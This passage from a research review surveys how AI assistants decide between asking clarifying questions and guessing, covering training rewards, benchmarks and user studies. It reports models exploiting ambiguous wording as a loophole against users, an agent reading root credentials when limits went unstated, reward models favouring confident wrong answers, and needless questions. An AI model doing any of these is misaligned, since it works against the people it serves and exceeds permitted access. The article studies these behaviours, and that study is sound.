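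To keep the assistant focused on the task, Kong and colleagues combine the information reward with a reward for the final outcome. They generate several conversations for each request and give the information reward less weight when the outcomes differ clearly. When every conversation succeeds or every one fails, the outcomes can't show which questions helped, so the assistant learns mainly from the information reward. This lets it keep learning on hard tasks, where it may ask a good question and still fail. However, needless questions are also most likely to go unpenalized when the outcomes are all the same.

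### Simulation costs and real users

Judging the end of a conversation takes many more messages than judging the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi compared six clarifying questions and one direct answer for each request. If a request has two readings, their method needs 12 simulated responses and 12 final answers in addition to the original seven replies. In each of three rounds, Berant and colleagues simulated at least 192 conversations for each of 1,776 AmbigQA training questions, more than a million in total. Wu and colleagues limited how many future turns they simulated, and found that two gave a good balance between benefit and computation. InfoPO's information reward needs no extra conversations because it recalculates probabilities for one that has already taken place.

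Over time, computing costs will probably matter less than how the simulated users behave. These users know what they want, read the question and give a relevant answer. Real parents sometimes don't, so simulated users who always cooperate will overstate the value of asking.

Wu and colleagues tested their assistant on real people, paying 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with either the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained one. Of those who used the trained model, 57% rated their finished document in the top band, compared with 39% of those who used the original. The trained model's users also finished about 10% faster than people using the original, and 16% faster than those using the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions.

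The setting favoured an assistant that asks questions. Writers had to exchange at least eight messages with it, so they couldn't take a quick answer and leave, and they judged their own documents. Even so, one writer complained that the trained assistant had asked for information they had already given.

None of the other training methods had such a test. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that real responses are noisier than simulated ones and call testing with people an important next step. Zhang, Knox and Choi designed double-turn labels so that human annotators could give them, but used only simulated users.

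Human labels would capture some of what the simulations miss, such as a question that is confusing or takes too long to answer. They would also cost more because each annotator would have to hold a short conversation before choosing. And an annotator without a daughter would still have to invent an answer to "What will she use it for?", so even these labels could understate how much the question helps.

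## Do current models guess or ask?

*Grounding Gaps* found that the 2023 chat models it tested asked fewer questions than people did. Models from 2025 and 2026 can ask useful questions, but many still answer first unless their instructions or software encourage them to ask.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) reports that several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mostly answered straight away when given ambiguous questions about facts, databases and charts. Nothing told the models that the questions were ambiguous. A simulated user had a short list of preferences, such as whether "senior" meant oldest or highest-ranking, and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong.

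The table shows how GPT-5.4 handled the factual questions under three sets of instructions. The first three columns of figures are averages per conversation, with irrelevant questions given less weight early in the conversation.

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
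| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Refined guidance on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

The 32% is about what guessing alone could achieve. Each question has about three readings on average. The test weights them equally, and an answer that fits one reading fails the others. Guessing would probably do better with real users, who tend to favour one reading. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask made its conversations worse on factual questions but better on charts, where the share of conversations without a fault rose from 20% to 30%. Every request in the test was ambiguous, so the results don't show how often these instructions would make the model ask needless questions about clear requests.

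*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), from the same month, tests whether a model can work out which object a speaker means, in clear cases as well as ambiguous ones. An untrained model that could ask questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one that never asked. After training, one version asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one. Models can therefore learn when to ask, at least in a narrow task where the researchers know exactly when a question is needed.

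### Deleting details from long tasks

A wrong assumption does more damage when an agent spends dozens of steps acting on it. Pu and colleagues built LHAW, a February 2026 benchmark, from office, coding and online-tool tasks that agents could already do at least in part. A language model picked details that seemed important and hard to guess, then deleted one or two of them. The deleted details could concern the goal, a constraint, an input like a file, or the context, such as which team should get a report.

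Agents then attempted each shortened task several times. The researchers called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, benign if every attempt succeeded, and divergent if some attempts succeeded but they didn't all end the same way. They discarded tasks that shortening had turned into different but complete ones, such as "find all users aged 18 to 34" becoming "find all users".

Agents tried the remaining 285 tasks with and without a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing detail. The table gives the share of the 100 online-tool tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

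| Effect of the gap | Model | Full request | Detail missing | Detail missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 14% | 76% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 73% | 77% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 53% | 63% |
| Benign (20 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 95% | 85% |

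Asking made a large difference only when the missing information was outcome-critical. The benign rows each changed by two tasks, in opposite directions.

GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in 73% and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. GPT-5.2's readiness to ask helped on the coding tasks, where it asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and its success rate stayed at 79%. But an AI judge found too much clarification in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, and the success rates don't account for the supervisor's time.

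Vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out. In a side test on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 30% of the time when the researchers deleted details and 19% when they replaced them with vague phrases. For example, a colour code for some spreadsheet cells became "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases often lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion may help them notice that something is missing. The word "cheap" could mislead a shopping agent in the same way, because it seems to give enough information to start.

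### Unclear goals and unstated limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared ambiguous information with missing information across 48 tasks. Each task had a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for instance, the full request is for a precise line count, the request with an ambiguous goal is for a suitable summary, and the request with a missing goal just names the file.

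The five models tested were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its actions. There were 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and met all its constraints, including any removed from the request.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
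|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77% | 99% | 77% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 26% | 94% | 25% | 13% | 32% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% | 32% | 37% |
| Context ambiguous | 30% | 92% | 28% | 12% | 34% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 16% | 29% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% | 6% | 37% |
| Constraints missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 3% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run in which an agent sensibly stopped to ask counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the average success of the same model and harness on the full version. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 32% of runs. About 95% of those runs had failed, and the matching full versions succeeded about 80% of the time. The estimated gain is 0.32 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 24 percentage points. This is probably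 optimistic, because it assumes the user supplies everything the request left out.

Missing constraints are more worrying, because agents finished the work as often as they did with full instructions but broke a rule every time. The scoring is harsh, since an agent can't follow a rule it has never seen, but agents should have paused before some of these violations. In one task, GLM-5.3 read a file of root credentials in all three runs, which it hadn't done when the request stated the limits. A missing goal can stop an agent from working and so give it a reason to ask, but an agent can finish the job without knowing the limits. For example, an agent that doesn't know the family's budget can buy a $900 laptop and report that the job is done.

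In all three areas, missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did, which seems to conflict with the side test on vague phrases. The difference probably comes from how the researchers wrote the requests. Many of Huang and colleagues' ambiguous versions still include the right option among several candidates, while a phrase like "a specific shade of blue" barely narrows the choice.

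Of the five models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates when requests were complete but ranked fourth and fifth when information was ambiguous or missing. The team didn't test the newer GPT-6 Astra, so the latest models may do better.

### Noticing a gap without asking about it

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) separates a model's uncertainty from how the model responds to it. The researchers used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI model which of 24 similar pieces to place. They rewrote the instructions at four levels, from more detailed than necessary to very vague, and gave them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

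GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 21 points with each step towards vagueness. Its coverage, the share of turns on which it placed any piece at all, fell by only about 9 points per step, so it mostly kept guessing. The newer models held back more, with coverage falling by about 24 points per step. As vagueness increased, all three models also reported more uncertainty when the researchers asked them how likely each piece was to be correct.

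When the models held back, they often didn't ask a question. On the original instructions, with the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 timed its questions fairly well, asking on 22.3% of the turns where the AI in the recording had placed the wrong piece and 11.1% of those where that AI had placed the right one.

The models reacted much less to gaps that didn't show in the wording. When the researchers kept the instruction the same and added look-alike pieces, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models still placed pieces about as often. A model's confidence often moved to a single look-alike instead of spreading over all of them. The laptop request has both kinds of gap, since "cheap" is visibly vague but nothing in the wording suggests video editing. An assistant with the same weakness might ask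 about the budget but not about the intended use, which matters more.

Poelitz and colleagues also asked 210 people to judge recorded placements, most of them without seeing the board. Some saw the AI's original message, which was often as vague as the instruction. Others saw a version that described the chosen piece precisely, sometimes with an expression of doubt.

| Message | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
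|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and doubt whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

The precise description works much like a stated assumption, because it lets people compare what the AI did with what they meant. It helped them catch mistakes without making them reject more correct placements. Expressing doubt helped further only when the researchers, who knew the answers, chose where to express it. The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, and hedging based on it made people reject more correct placements.

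### Using ambiguity as a loophole

Models can also recognise an ambiguity and exploit it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of some object, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked what the user wanted, it always said more than one, so it hadn't misunderstood. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the ambiguity of "some", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one.

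Claude did exploit another kind of ambiguity. In a card game, the score depended on whether a card was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'". The "and" and "or" can be grouped in two ways, and Claude tended to choose whichever grouping earned more points, even when the researchers swapped the payoffs. It was far from consistent, but it did this more often than the other commercial models tested.

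These models are now old, and their instructions gave them the competing goal, so the study doesn't show that assistants look for loopholes on their own. But businesses do give assistants goals. A shop's assistant told to maximise sales could call a $600 laptop cheap even if it could correctly predict that the parent meant something cheaper, so better detection of vague words wouldn't prevent this.

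Models can also fail to act on an ambiguity even when they have no competing goal, as the older models in *Knowing but Not Showing* did. They asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, although the passages couldn't show which reading the user meant.

### What behaviour can show about a reward model

A model that guesses may have learned to from a reward model that favoured guesses, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone. The same model may ask much more or less often depending on its instructions. In one of Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts when the prompt described the user as a busy executive, and 266 when it described the user as sitting nearby, waiting to answer.

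How often a model asks also depends on the harness. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of its underspecified runs with a harness called NullClaw and 3% with one called OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (11%) than with OpenClaw (19%). Each model's training rewards were the same in both harnesses, so they alone can't explain these differences.

Results also vary between tests. GPT-4.1 asked least in the puzzle study. But *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which compares a model's conversations with the best achievable ones, ranked it second on factual questions, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

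An assistant's behaviour doesn't reliably show how good its reward model is, because other training can hide the reward model's faults or merits. An assistant might learn to ask from example conversations, or from a separate reward for useful questions like CLARITI's, even if its main reward model scores questions too low. Another might ask so rarely that a good reward model has no questions to reward. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows only that its training didn't stop it from asking in nearly every attempt at the online-tool tasks when it had a tool for asking.

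A developer could isolate the reward model's effect by training two copies of an assistant identically except for the reward model, then running both with the same prompts and harness. Testing the reward model directly would take fewer resources.

### A proposed test of a reward model

The following is a proposed design with invented values, not a published experiment. A reward model scores the same four replies to the laptop request: a guess that recommends the school laptop, the same recommendation with a stated assumption, an Overton response, and "What will she use it for?" The wording of the replies stays fixed while the request changes:

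- *Use stated:* "Recommend a cheap laptop for my daughter's school work."
- *Use omitted:* "Recommend a cheap laptop for my daughter."
- *Use omitted at high stakes:* the same request, followed by "I'm ordering it today and can't return it."

Suppose 90% of parents who don't say what the laptop is for want it for school work. Stating that assumption lowers the value of a correct recommendation by 0.02, and when the assumption is wrong, 30% of parents notice and correct it. A wrong laptop is worth 0 if the parent can return it and −5 if not. The other values are the same as in the earlier examples.

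| Reply | Use stated | Use omitted | Use omitted at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Stated assumption | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Overton response | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifying question | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A good reward model should rank both recommendations above the question in the first two versions and below it in the third. A reward model that always favours confident answers would fail the third version, and one that always favours questions would fail the first two. The stated assumption is only 0.01 ahead of the guess in the second version, which is too small a difference to count as a test.

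Scores are comparable only between replies to the same request, so the researchers should look at the gap between the two replies' scores in each version. The value of asking minus the value of guessing rises from −0.2 to −0.1 to +0.4, so the score gap should also move in favour of asking each time, even if the reward model uses a different scale.

The price limit is a useful control. In the earlier example, if the parent mentions school work but gives no limit, a $400 recommendation was worth 0.93 and a question about the budget 0.80. The recommendation should therefore still score higher whether the request says "cheap" or "about $400". A reward model that favours questions whenever any detail is missing would fail this test. The question could score higher when the stakes are high, with a hard limit and no returns.

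The researchers would need many requests, several wordings of each reply, and questions and answers of similar length. They should also ask people who send such requests what they meant, instead of inventing the 90%, and count only rankings that hold across a reasonable range of values. They could also add "She edits video" and see whether the school laptop's score falls. If it doesn't, the reward model may not have learned that video editing needs a better machine, and a low score for the question would be hard to interpret.

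*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the same answers with and without the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Their accuracy at picking correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained it. A stated assumption, such as "I've assumed she needs it for school work", might lose points for a similar reason, although it expresses doubt about the request rather than the facts.

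The team reduced this bias by finding and removing a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Researchers could look for a similar direction that separates questions from answers, but removing it would be a mistake if it also carried information about when a question is useful.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that reward models often score an attempted answer higher than declining to answer, even when the supplied documents don't contain enough information. This is closer to the choice between guessing and asking, but asking should be scored differently from declining because a question can lead to a better answer, while declining ends the exchange.

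Pitis and colleagues' paired examples, in which a change of context reverses the correct ranking, come closest to the proposed method. To turn these pairs into the proposed test, researchers would need to add a clarifying question to the set of replies, include a version with no context, and vary how serious a mistake would be. Wang and colleagues' flip rate, the share of initially correct predictions that reverse when they should, would be a suitable score.
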